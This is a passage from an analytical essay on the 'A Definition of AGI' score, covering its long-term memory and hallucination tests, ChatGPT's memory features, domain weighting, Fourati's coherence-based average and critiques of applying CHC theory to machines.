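2. The model does 48 hours' worth of other things.
3. The grader opens a new session, without tools, and asks the model to name the words in any order.
4. The grader calculates two figures. Recall is the number of correct words divided by the number in the original set. Precision is the number of correct words divided by the number of words the model named. Both must be at least 90%.

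A model that names 18 of the 20 words and adds one that was not there has 90% recall and 95% precision, so it passes. If it adds three, its precision drops to 86% and it fails. The grader also runs a version with a slideshow of images.

Few adults could name 18 of 20 unrelated words two days later unless they had rehearsed them. Some other tasks, such as reproducing a limerick or a three-step mathematical proof exactly, are at least as hard. These tasks are closer to the paper's description of 100% as mastery of everything tested than to what an ordinary educated adult can do.

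Most of the storage tasks are closer to everyday life. The model meets several fictional people and later has to say which one is the botanist. It reads a 3,000-word story and answers questions about the characters' motives. It learns a named cipher and uses it two days later. In one task, a user mentions that they now weigh 160 pounds instead of 155, and a week later asks for their body mass index. The model has to use the new weight without a reminder. For someone 5 feet 8 inches tall, the correct answer is 24.3, and a model that used the old weight would answer 23.6.

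The paper does not define how much activity counts as 48 hours' worth of experiences, so two graders could set quite different tests. For storage, it reports only the zeros for the three groups of tasks, without results for individual items. Khoja and Hiscott give the technical reason for the zeros. Developers freeze a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, when training ends. Nothing a user tells the model afterward changes the weights, so each new session starts with the same ones.

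The zero lowers GPT-5's score by 10 points when the domain scores are simply added, but by far more under the formulas in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which limit how far strong domains can make up for weak ones.

### Long prompts and document search

People who use language models for long projects have found ways around this amnesia. One is to put everything relevant, such as a program's entire code, into the context window, the text that a model can take in at once. Another is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt.

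Hendrycks and colleagues call both methods "capability contortions" because they use a strong ability to cover for a missing one. A long context window uses working memory in place of long-term storage. They object that this is inefficient, takes a lot of computation, can overload the mechanism that picks out the relevant parts of a model's input, and fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

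A rough calculation supports the last point. Someone who read for 16 hours a day at 250 words a minute would read about 480,000 words in two days, or around 640,000 tokens, and about 2.2 million tokens in a week. A model with a million-token window could hold two days of this reading but not a week, and pictures and sound would take up more room. Choosing what to put in the window is also difficult. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that even a system that recalls every stored fact can fail if it retrieves irrelevant material or floods the model's context.

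Hendrycks and colleagues argue that document search hides two separate weaknesses. The model cannot reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no lasting record of its own experience that it can update. As an example of a real solution, they suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience. This might be a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights that developers can train without changing the original model.

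*A bad definition of AGI*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2025, argues that the line between a contortion and a real ability is arbitrary. Reasoning models write out their steps before answering, which could also count as using a strength in writing to cover for a weakness in logic. Hendrycks and colleagues allowed this, since GPT-5 in "Auto" mode would have reasoned in writing on some questions. The critique adds that heavy computation cannot be what defines a contortion, since training a model also requires it. It argues more broadly that a future AI might consist of several parts that are intelligent only in combination. Such an AI would fail a test that turned off some of its parts, however capable it was as a whole.

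This objection works better for saved notes than for long prompts. Written reasoning solves the logic problems in the test, but a long prompt solves the storage problem only if someone supplies the same material again in the next session. If a system writes notes in one session and consults them in the next without help, however, the information has lasted, which is what the tests are meant to establish.

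Bronsdon's (2026) *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* observes that most people, too, need notes and databases to match what a photographic memory could do. Using a shopping list is not considered evidence of amnesia. But examiners do not allow notes in a memory test, because they want to know what a person can recall unaided. It is hard to decide what "unaided" means for an AI product when the developer has built the notes into it.

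Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind take a different view from Hendrycks and his co-authors. They argue that terms like "long-term memory" refer to mechanisms in the human brain that a machine may not share, so a test should measure how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism. They would evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that a model would then seem more intelligent with better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If a system can look up historical events on the internet, a history quiz no longer tests its memory. At a minimum, they would give human participants the same tools. In the 20-word test, people could then write the words down, and almost everyone would pass.

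Hendrycks and colleagues had already answered part of the objection in the original paper. They want to find out whether a system has each underlying ability, not whether it can compensate for lacking one. They also argue that looking facts up in a database cannot replace the integrated memory needed for real learning and personalization, and that confusing the two leads people to misjudge how close AGI is.

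This is a good reason to want more than saved notes, but many of the paper's tasks do not require more. A text file can hold a phone number, a grocery list, a limerick or the rules of a cipher. The tests check only whether information is available in a later session, so they can't show whether it came from changed weights or a file. Only the ban on external tools might exclude saved notes, and the paper's one example of such a tool is internet search.

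### Was ChatGPT's memory on?

ChatGPT already had a memory feature when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced the first tests in February 2024. Users could ask ChatGPT to remember something, or it could pick up details itself. In April 2025, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT also draw on all of a paying user's past conversations, and in June it gave free users a lighter version that covered recent ones.

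In one of OpenAI's examples from 2024, a user tells ChatGPT that they like meeting notes with headlines, bullet points and a list of actions at the end, and ChatGPT formats later notes that way. The definition awards a point for a very similar task, which is to follow preferences such as "always use the Oxford comma" over time.

The paper does not say whether the graders had ChatGPT's memory feature on. They could have switched it off in the settings or used a temporary chat, which at the time neither used nor updated memory. They could also have left it on and either counted it as an external tool or found that it failed. If memory was off, the zero describes the model alone, whereas GPT-5's points for hearing and for making pictures most likely depended on other parts of ChatGPT.

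With memory on, GPT-5 would probably still have scored low. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, compares the original saved memories to a person who took a few notes and forgot everything else. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the 2025 system scored 67.9% on recalling facts about the user and 55.3% on following the user's preferences. The second score is far below what the definition requires, which is that a model follow preferences consistently and without prompting.

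About four of the ten storage points also depend largely on faces, voices, films or diagrams, for which text notes would help only a little. GPT-5 might have earned a point or two for short texts that a user had explicitly asked it to save. If the product's memory counts, a score of zero may be slightly too low, but the paper's basic finding about storage would stand.

### Memory across sessions in 2026

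OpenAI's 2026 memory system relies on a process the company calls dreaming. Background software goes through a user's past conversations and combines them into an up-to-date account of what matters to that user, which new chats can draw on. If someone mentions a trip to Singapore in July, the system later updates the entry to show that the trip has happened, so that ChatGPT stops recommending restaurants there. OpenAI does not describe any change to the model's weights.

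| OpenAI's memory tests | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The greatest improvement was in keeping information current, which the body mass index task also tests. Exact recall may still be a problem. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the feature does not retain every detail of every conversation, and that ChatGPT selects which available information is relevant to a response. This makes sense for an assistant, but ChatGPT could lose points when the grader asks for a limerick word for word.

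Researchers outside OpenAI often use a test called LongMemEval. A memory system processes a long history of chats between a user and an assistant, then answers questions about it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the five abilities the test covers: picking out facts, combining information from several sessions, keeping track of when things happened, replacing outdated facts, and reporting when the history does not contain the answer. The definition includes a similar task, in which a user asks whether they talked about one subject before or after another.

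According to *Beyond Recall* (2026), published LongMemEval scores for memory systems range from 68% to 85%, depending on the system, the underlying model and the version of the test. These scores show that software can carry a good deal of information from one conversation to another. But LongMemEval uses text chats, so it does not cover faces, voices, films or diagrams. The systems also tend to search stored records, a method Hendrycks and colleagues consider a workaround. *Beyond Recall* separately tests personalization by checking whether a system's picture of a user captures how that person reasons. It finds that a system at the top of the LongMemEval rankings can score near the bottom on this test.

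Another benchmark, EpBench, is closer to the definition's story task. *MemMachine* (2026) describes it as a test of memory for events in artificial narratives of 100,000 to a million tokens. The definition's story is only 3,000 words long, but the model has to remember it through two days' worth of other activity.

Stored information can also make a system worse. Bronsdon cites a 2026 experiment in which the relevant facts changed after an agent had recorded them. An agent that kept adding entries without removing old ones scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. An agent that let the latest entry overwrite earlier ones also scored 0.21. He also cites a survey of 435 papers on agents that run continuously, which found that researchers had focused more on collecting and retrieving information than on correcting or discarding it. A model with a large store of notes may therefore still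 fail the definition's tests, because some of them require it to replace what it knew before.

No one appears to have published a run of a 2026 model or memory system under the paper's storage protocol. OpenAI's tests and LongMemEval use different questions and scoring, so their percentages do not convert into points. Success on ARC-AGI-3 does not show how a model would score either. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes carrying lessons from one level to the next as continual learning, but this takes much less time than the two days or a week in the definition. A late-2026 product would probably earn some storage points if the graders allowed its built-in memory, while a model without such a feature would probably still get zero.

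### Fluency

Retrieval has two parts, fluency and avoiding hallucination. Fluency is worth 6 points, one for each of six kinds of task. The usual time limit is 60 seconds, and the model must do at least as well as a typical well-educated adult in the number and originality of its answers. Four of the tasks need only text:

- listing ideas, such as uses for a pencil
- finding different ways to express the same thing
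- suggesting solutions to a practical problem, such as getting a reluctant child to go to school
- listing words that share a feature other than meaning, such as words that rhyme with "tone"

Language models write quickly and have seen a vast amount of text, so these tasks suit them. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored 4. GPT-4's points must come from the four text tasks, because the other two need vision or drawing. The same is probably true of GPT-5.

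Another task is to name objects in a slideshow as fast as possible, which requires live video. The pass mark is a Stroop effect under 90 milliseconds. The Stroop effect is the extra time people take to name the color a word appears in when the word itself names a different color, such as "red" in blue letters. The effect is an odd measure of naming speed for a machine, because a model that took four seconds to answer every item would have a Stroop effect of zero and meet the numerical requirement, although it would be far too slow for the slideshow.

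The last task is drawing, for example making as many different designs as possible by connecting dots with exactly four straight lines.

### Hallucination

The other 4 retrieval points are for not making things up. Some of the paper's examples have a false premise. One asks for Napoleon's main strategy in his South African campaign, though he never fought one. Another asks about Winston Churchill's 1961 inaugural address and quotes a line that was not his. The numerical requirement is a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of highly specific factual questions, with internet search turned off.

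Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions, over six times the limit. GPT-4 also did badly, and neither model earned any of the 4 points. Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less often. Khoja and Hiscott write that these models were approaching the human rate, but give no figure for it.

People's scores would depend heavily on whether they guess. Most would not know the answers to many of the questions, but they could avoid errors by admitting it. Suppose someone gets 6 of 100 questions right and 3 wrong, and answers "I don't know" to the other 91. Khoja and Hiscott count hallucinations as a share of all questions, so this person's rate would be 3%, which is a pass. If the same person guessed at ten more questions and got them all wrong, the rate would be 13%, a clear failure. Someone used to exams that don't penalize wrong answers might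 well do that, so the instructions would matter.

The choice of denominator matters just as much. Suppose a model gets 50 of the 100 questions right and 31 wrong, and declines to answer 19. It knows far more than the cautious person, but its hallucination rate is 31%, compared with the person's 3%. If the grader divided errors by the number of questions each had attempted, the rates would be 38% for the model and 33% for the person, and both would fail.

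Because the hallucination rate is measured over all questions, the 5% limit mainly rewards knowing when not to answer. A system that refused every question would have a rate of zero. The pass mark is only a minimum, so a grader could fail such a system anyway. Restraint still deserves its own measure, since users are better off with an admission of ignorance than a confident mistake, and the definition already gives credit for factual knowledge in another domain.

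*GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, led several important benchmarks but still had difficulty distinguishing questions it could answer correctly from those it could not.

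## Adding ten domains into one percentage

The AGI Score is a plain sum. If *d*₁ to *d*₁₀ are the points a model earns in the ten domains, each from 0 to 10, then

AGI Score = *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*₁₀

Dividing each domain result by 10 gives a proficiency *s* between 0 and 1. GPT-5's proficiency is 1 in mathematics, 0.7 in reasoning and 0 in long-term storage. The AGI Score is the ordinary average of the ten proficiencies, expressed as a percentage.

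### Equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues give each domain 10 points "to prioritize breadth" and to cover the major areas of cognition. They accept that other weights could be reasonable.

Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that equal weighting amounts to a strong claim that all abilities matter equally, so it is not neutral. He would base the weights mainly on how closely each ability tracks the general factor in people, and partly on which abilities the others depend on. His example gives 14% to reasoning, 13% each to knowledge and mathematics, and 12% each to working memory and the reading-and-writing domain. Vision and hearing get 8% each, storage and retrieval 7% each, and speed 6%.

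The table applies his weights, and some simpler changes, to the published domain scores.

| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal domains | 27% | 57% |
| Speed dropped | 27% | 60% |
| Vision, hearing and speed dropped | 34% | 63% |
| Storage and retrieval merged into one domain | 28% | 61% |
| Storage counted twice | 25% | 52% |
| Reynolds's example weights | 30% | 64% |

GPT-5 stays between 52% and 64%, and its lead over GPT-4 stays between 27 and 34 points. No choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 scored at least as high in every domain. Later models may be harder to rank. Suppose one company raises GPT-5's speed score by 6 points and another raises its storage score by 5. With equal weights, the faster model leads by 63% to 62%, but if storage counts twice, the model with the better memory leads by 61% to 57%.

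Reynolds's weights raise GPT-5's score, although he thinks a system that cannot retain anything lacks something essential to general intelligence. He gives memory storage only 7%, less than its current weight, because he relies heavily on data about people. Nearly everyone who takes an intelligence test can form lasting memories, so human test results contain little information about a mind that can't. He presents the weights as a starting point, to be revised once researchers can weaken one ability in an AI system and see which others get worse.

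Equal points also don't give the domains equal influence, because the tasks overlap. Vision is nominally worth 10 points, but another 10 depend on pictures (2 in reasoning, 6 in working memory and 2 in fluency), so a model that could neither see nor draw would lose at least 20. Moving a mouse pointer quickly and planning are each worth one point.

The choice of abilities to include can matter more than their exact weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) also starts from CHC theory but produces a very different index. LAPITHS is a framework for judging whether an AI system works in a humanlike way, rather than whether it is AGI. One part of it scores generality. Half of that score is the average of four cognitive domains (quantitative knowledge, reasoning, vision and language), and the other half is for sensory and motor abilities such as touch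 and movement. Each domain gets 0, 0.5 or 1.

The group applied the index to Centaur, a language model that other researchers had trained on more than ten million human decisions from psychology experiments. Centaur got full marks for quantitative knowledge, reasoning and language, and zero for vision and for sensory and motor ability. Its average across the four cognitive domains is therefore 0.75, and its generality score is half of that, reported as 0.37. If all five domains counted equally, it would score 0.6. A system without a body cannot get a generality score above 0.5, whereas the AGI Score gives no points for bodily skill. The generality score also leaves out memory and speed, so a system with no lasting memory loses no points for that.

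Generality makes up a quarter of the overall LAPITHS score, so sensory and motor ability counts for an eighth of the total. Half of the total depends on whether the system's internal mechanisms match theories of human cognition, and the last quarter on how closely its performance, including its errors, resembles people's. Centaur scored 0.42 overall, and between 0.32 and 0.51 when Da Pelo and colleagues raised and lowered individual weights by 30%. The AGI Score varies less under a similar test. GPT-5 stays between 55% and 59% when any one domain's weight changes by 30% and the other nine are rescaled to match.

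### Halfway to AGI

Khoja and Hiscott describe GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI. In the paper, the score means more literally that current systems can solve about half of the often simple assessments. A score of 57% would mean 57% of the distance to AGI only if every point were an equally large step, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

The missing points differ in difficulty. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary research and engineering to supply nearly all the missing abilities, but they think lasting memory needs a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models. By that estimate, 33 of GPT-5's 43 missing points require only ordinary work, and the other 10 depend on a breakthrough. If the breakthrough took longer than everything else, a model could reach 90% with more than half the wait remaining.

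Pass marks also make the score move in jumps, as with the percentile bands for induction, so progress below the required standard does not show. GPT-4's zero for reasoning is misleading because the model could have solved a fair number of the puzzles without reaching the standard on any task. Part of the rise from 27% to 57% may therefore reflect abilities that GPT-4 already had in a weaker form.

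Ability beyond the required standard earns no extra points. Khoja and Hiscott note that the best language models of 2025 reached gold-medal level at the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, so further improvement in the subject could not raise its score. It had 9 of the 10 points for general knowledge, although Khoja and Hiscott consider such models far more knowledgeable than any person.

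This ceiling makes sense in a definition of human-level ability, since a model should not be able to make up for poor vision by proving harder theorems. But it also means the score leaves out much of what AI developers achieve. Two models that score 57% could differ greatly in mathematical ability, and a company could make a major advance without raising its model's score.

### A stricter average

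The ceiling limits how far one ability can compensate for another, but ten points for mathematics still offset ten missing points for memory. Fares Fourati, a researcher at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, objects to this in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. He argues that human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory, and that the weakest component often limits a complex system. He concludes that general intelligence should require adequate ability in every domain.

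His alternative uses the generalized mean, a family of averages that includes the ordinary one. For ten proficiencies, it is

*M*(*p*) = [(*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* controls how much a strong domain can offset a weak one. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten proficiencies. When *p* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which depends even more on the weakest domains.

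If a system is scored on only two domains and its proficiencies are 1 and 0.25, the ordinary average is 0.625, the geometric mean is 0.5 and the harmonic mean is 0.4. If both proficiencies were 0.625, all three averages would be 0.625. The formula penalizes uneven proficiencies, and the penalty grows as *p* falls.

Fourati does not settle on one value of *p*. He calculates the mean for values from −1 to 1 and averages the results, which amounts to finding the area under the curve and dividing by its width:

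Coherence score = ½ ∫ *M*(*p*) d*p*, from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1

He used the domain scores from the first announcement, in which GPT-5 had 5 points for working memory and a total of 58%.

| Average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| *p* = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence score | 7% | 24% |

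With the corrected total of 57%, GPT-5's coherence score would be about 23%. Both models score much lower on coherence than on the AGI Score, but GPT-5's coherence score is more than three times GPT-4's, while its AGI Score is about twice as high.

### What a single zero does

A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so GPT-5's should be 0%. It comes out at 16% because Fourati replaces every zero with 0.000001 to keep the formulas from breaking down. He describes this value as a minimum level of competence or a noise floor in the measurements, and considers it too small to affect the proficiencies.

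It has a large effect on the result. GPT-5's other nine proficiencies are the same whatever the floor, but the geometric mean changes as follows:

- with a floor of 0.000000001, it is 8%
- with a floor of 0.000001, it is 16%
- with a floor of 0.01, it is 39%

The coherence score is less sensitive to the floor because it averages over many values of *p*, but raising the floor from one in a million to 0.01 would still raise the score from 24% to about 36%. Nothing in the data favors the smaller floor. The tests are scored in whole points, so the lowest nonzero proficiency in any domain is 0.1. If the floor represents measurement noise, one in a million is far too precise.

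GPT-5's coherence score is 24%, compared with its AGI Score of 58%, and nearly all of the gap comes from its zero for storage. Without that domain, its ordinary average would be 64% and its coherence score about 59%, so unevenness among the other nine domains lowers its score by only about 5 points. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that gains 3 points for storage and is otherwise identical. Its AGI Score would be 61%, and its coherence score would rise to about 55%. Even one storage point would double GPT-5's coherence score, to roughly 49%.

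A system with nine perfect domains and a zero in the tenth would have an AGI Score of 90%. With Fourati's floor, its geometric mean would be 25% and its coherence score 38%. A system with a proficiency of 0.4 in every domain would rank slightly higher on coherence, at 40%. The first system would be far more useful for almost any task that fits into one session. The second might be better for a job that required learning over several months, although with a proficiency of 0.4 it would not do the job well.

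The coherence score also treats all zeros alike. A deaf adult with full marks in the other nine domains would get 38%, the same as a system that forgot everything overnight but had full marks elsewhere, although deafness is no obstacle to general intelligence. Fourati's argument that abilities depend on one another would justify a heavy penalty for missing an ability that many others depend on, but his formula keeps the equal weights and so applies that penalty to every domain. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing with no points for storage, which is evidence that the dependence is weaker in machines.

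In an appendix, Fourati extends the method to the abilities within each domain and concludes that even 24% is too generous. GPT-5's reasoning score drops from 70% to 19%, and its vision and hearing scores fall to almost zero. The method is so severe that earning the single point for adaptation would have raised GPT-5's reasoning score to 76%.

### The comparison with ARC-AGI-2

Fourati defends his measure by comparing its scores with results on other tests. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%, closer to GPT-5's coherence score of 24% than to its AGI score of 58%. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, GPT-4 scored about 6%, close to its coherence score of 7%.

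The closeness of the two scores is weak evidence. One is a percentage of puzzles solved and the other a percentage of general intelligence, and the gap between them depends on how hard the test's designers made the puzzles. Fourati's appendix includes results for GPT-5.1, a slightly later model, on 17 benchmarks, and they vary so widely that almost any overall score would be close to one of them. GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% on one set of mathematics problems, 17.6% on ARC-AGI-2, 34.9% on a test of factual recall and 94.0% on another mathematics test.

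The comparison also doesn't test what distinguishes the coherence score from the ordinary average. GPT-5's coherence score is low mainly because it has no points for storage, but solving a grid puzzle doesn't require remembering anything from two days earlier. If GPT-5 had gained lasting memory and nothing else, its coherence score would have risen well above 50%, while its ARC-AGI-2 result would probably have stayed about the same. A proper test would check across many models whether the coherence score predicted success at varied, long-running work better than the ordinary average did.

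Fourati also applied his formula to the 17 benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 67%, compared with an ordinary average of 72%. The difference was small because none of its results was near zero and the benchmarks did not cover lasting memory, the domain that had lowered GPT-5's score so much. Fourati warns that no percentage can represent progress toward AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability, and that a system with a serious gap in one of them should not be described as a given fraction of AGI.

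### The total and the profile

Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They provide the total for convenience and say it could mislead, because a simple sum can hide the failure of an ability that others depend on. Their example is a system with an AGI Score of 90% but zero for long-term storage. This form of amnesia would severely limit what it could do. Since storage is worth 10 points, the system must have full marks in the other nine domains, which is the same case that Fourati's formula scores at 38%.

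*A Definition of AGI* compares a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its overall power. That comparison fits Fourati's approach better than the paper's own sum. If an engine has no fuel pump, improving its other parts won't make it run, but each improvement would raise a summed score. The paper therefore recommends publishing the cognitive profile alongside the total score. Fourati also thinks no single number is enough and recommends reporting the ordinary average next to stricter ones.

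Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains more generally what an average can hide, using the example of a system that has the same average score on 100 items before and after some change. Every item may have stayed the same. Half may have improved by 0.2 while the other half got worse by 0.2. Or nothing may have moved, but ten items were serious failures before the change and still are. Only the first case would reassure someone who had to rely on the system.

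Reynolds cites a real experiment that resembles the second case. Researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and compared the results in 32 pairings of models and benchmarks. The average score typically changed by 0.7 percentage points, but individual items typically moved up or down by 6.8 points, and most of these movements canceled out.

The same could happen between two versions of an AI product. If GPT-5's successor had 6 points for storage and none for hearing, with everything else unchanged, its AGI Score would still be 57%. Its coherence score would also stay the same, because Fourati's formula does not depend on which domain has which score. Only the profile would show that the new system had gained the ability to remember its users and lost the ability to hear them.

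Even in the profile of ten domain scores, models with different abilities can get the same score. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each have 4 points for long-term retrieval, all for fluency. A model that never hallucinated but was too slow or unoriginal to earn any fluency points would also have 4. For someone choosing a model to look up drug doses, hallucination is the most important difference between them, and it appears only in the results for the separate abilities.

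## Whether a theory of human differences can score machines

The ten domains owe much of their credibility to Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as the model of human intelligence with the most evidence behind it, and psychologists have more than a century of test results to draw on. But all those results come from people, and critics doubt that they can support a percentage given to a machine.

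### Disputes over CHC theory

*Giftedness*, a 2026 review of theories about gifted people, reports that psychologists consider CHC theory the most widely recognized classification of human mental abilities. Wide recognition doesn't mean the evidence for the theory is strong, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves refer readers to two 2019 articles that discuss its limits.

The most basic complaint is that the theory classifies abilities without explaining them. It groups tests whose results go together, but it explains little of what happens in someone's mind during a test and makes few predictions that an experiment could disprove. Any theory that rests mainly on factor analysis has this problem, because different mechanisms can produce the same correlations. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, describes several explanations for why people who do well on one mental test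 tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman, who noticed the pattern in 1904, attributed it to a single general ability. Another explanation, from 1916, is that each test draws on many small mental processes and any two tests share some of them. According to a third, separate abilities strengthen one another as a child develops. All three predict positive correlations, so the correlations alone can't show which is right.

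Critics also point out that independent researchers have not consistently found the same broad abilities, and that the theory is too closely tied to one battery, the Woodcock–Johnson tests. History supports the second criticism. McGrew, who co-wrote the third edition of those tests, recounts that Carroll and Horn both consulted with the teams writing successive editions. Results from a test developed alongside a theory will tend to fit that theory, so support from an unrelated battery would be stronger evidence.

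The critics' most serious practical objection is that there is no good evidence that a profile of CHC abilities helps teachers identify or treat learning disorders in schoolchildren. The AGI Score has a similar gap, since no one has yet shown that a model's ten domain results predict how well it will do at particular kinds of work.

McGrew defends CHC theory by comparing it with what came before. He says that psychologists in the late 20th century interpreted intelligence tests with a "duct-taped mash-up" of isolated findings, old theories fitted to new tests, and clinical lore, and that Carroll gave them their first defensible classification based on data. This is a good argument for using the theory to classify abilities, which is nearly all that a checklist for machines requires. Even if psychologists have drawn the line between two abilities in the wrong place, the tasks on either side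 of it are still worth testing. But Hendrycks and colleagues want more than a checklist, because they aim to find out whether an AI has the same underlying narrow abilities as people.

### The same test in a person and a model

Factor analysis depends on differences between people. If everyone does some part of a test equally well, that part has no effect on who scores higher, and the analysis can't detect it. Psychologists rely on this when they design a test to isolate one ability.

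Suppose that solving a picture puzzle requires seeing the figures correctly and then working out the rule. Nearly every adult sees the figures correctly, say 99% of the time. An adult who then works out the rule 45% of the time will solve about 45% of the puzzles, and one who works it out 90% of the time will solve about 89%, so the puzzles test reasoning well in this group. A model that works out the rule 90% of the time but sees the figures correctly only half the time will solve 45%, the same as the weaker adult, because it misreads so many figures. If the tester describes the puzzles in words, the model's score will double, but seeing the figures better would barely help the weaker adult.

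Models' better results on the verbal form of Raven's matrices fit this pattern. The definition reduces the problem by scoring the verbal and visual forms separately, but neither form measures a model's induction alone. A written description already identifies the shapes, positions and quantities that someone looking at the grid has to pick out before searching for a rule. The verbal form may therefore overstate a model's ability to find patterns, and the visual form may understate it.

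Another example is letter counting, such as the definition's question of how many times "r" appears in "raspberry". Hendrycks and colleagues relate this part of the test to reading decoding, the human skill of recognizing written words. An adult who couldn't answer would probably have trouble reading. GPT-4 got no points for letters and words, but 2 of the 3 points for reading comprehension and all 3 for writing. It receives text as tokens, not letters, so its failure is little evidence of whether it can read.

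Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind treat this direct intake of text as a separate form of perception that people don't have. They suggest judging it by whether the machine understands a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

The linguist Emily M. Bender of the University of Washington and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, made the general objection in December 2025 on their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. It concerns construct validity, the evidence that a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. They think this evidence is shaky even when the tests are given to people. Bender argued that, in any case, researchers can't take a human test and "use it to measure something else without redoing the construct validity work". Hanna added that the same problem arises whenever graders substitute new tasks, as the definition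 encourages them to do.

Hanna and Bender also reject the idea that AI and human cognition lie on one scale, and they call the attempt to quantify intelligence a eugenic project. They cite Raymond Cattell's writings on race and eugenics, and a 1994 public statement on intelligence research that Carroll signed after *The Bell Curve* was published. Hanna acknowledged that psychometrics was not her field and that she had started with Wikipedia. This history is a good reason to be careful about ranking people, but it doesn't show whether a test of word recall measures recall in a machine. Bender also inaccurately describes CHC theory as a way to rank people by one general factor, though Horn, one of the theory's founders, rejected that factor.

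The argument about validity is much stronger. To answer it, researchers would need to show that different tests of the same ability agree across many models, that irrelevant changes such as the size of a picture make little difference, and that the results predict performance on tasks that need the ability. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions or using similar new ones, mainly to catch models that have trained on the test. This would expose memorized answers, but it wouldn't reveal that a reasoning test was really measuring visual perception, because a model that misreads one grid will probably misread the next.

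### Additions to the human list

The definition includes some abilities that psychologists don't usually test in people. Avoiding hallucination, making images and videos, and speaking in a natural, responsive voice are together worth 10 of the 100 points, of which GPT-4 earned none and GPT-5 earned 4. Removing them would raise GPT-4's score from 27% to 30% and GPT-5's from 57% to 59%, so they hardly affect the totals.

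Many of the tests also come from outside the CHC tradition, although Hendrycks and colleagues write that they use "the gauntlet of cognitive batteries used to test people". The usual pass mark for science, social science and history is 5, the top score, on Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students take for college credit. For writing, it is 4 out of 6 on essay questions from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. Most of the reading tests are datasets that computer scientists use to evaluate language models.

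The paper lists the closest CHC ability next to most of these areas, but some of the matches are loose. It matches social science to "Geography Achievement", even though the subjects include psychology, comparative government and two branches of economics. Advanced Placement exams are a sensible way to test what an educated person knows, but the research behind CHC theory is no evidence that these were the right subjects to choose.

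Hallucination is the easiest of the three additions to justify. Inventing facts is a common and harmful failure in language models, and a battery designed for healthy adults would have little reason to check for it. Image generation is harder to defend as part of a human standard, since Burnell and colleagues list it among the abilities that AI systems have and people lack. A well-educated adult without a camera or software could not produce a short video of someone typing, and so would lose a point on a test whose standard is a well-educated adult.

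Hendrycks and colleagues justify starting with human abilities by saying that people are "the only existing example of general intelligence". This makes human psychology an obvious source for a list of abilities, but with only one example, it is hard to tell which features are essential to general intelligence and which just happen to be human.

*A bad definition of AGI*, the LessWrong critique, distinguishes two claims that the definition could be making, that some AGIs would score 100% and that all of them would. The first is fairly safe, because a system that could do everything on the list would be very general. The second would exclude any AGI whose mind was organized differently from ours, such as one made of parts that are intelligent only together. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, because it shows that a system lacks some human abilities, but not necessarily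 that it lacks general intelligence.

The score can also be defended on the grounds that most of its tasks don't need to predict anything as broad as general ability. Psychologists who use matrices as a proxy for general ability rely on correlations among people. But a model that recognizes a person it met last week has shown that it can do so, whatever the correlations among humans. This defense works well for storage, speech recognition and arithmetic. It is weaker for induction, where the points are for a general ability to find rules and the puzzles are only a sample of it.

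### A general factor in models' scores

Researchers can study machine abilities without relying on human data by treating models as the test-takers and looking for correlations among their scores. Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, did this with 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so his main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on all five of these benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

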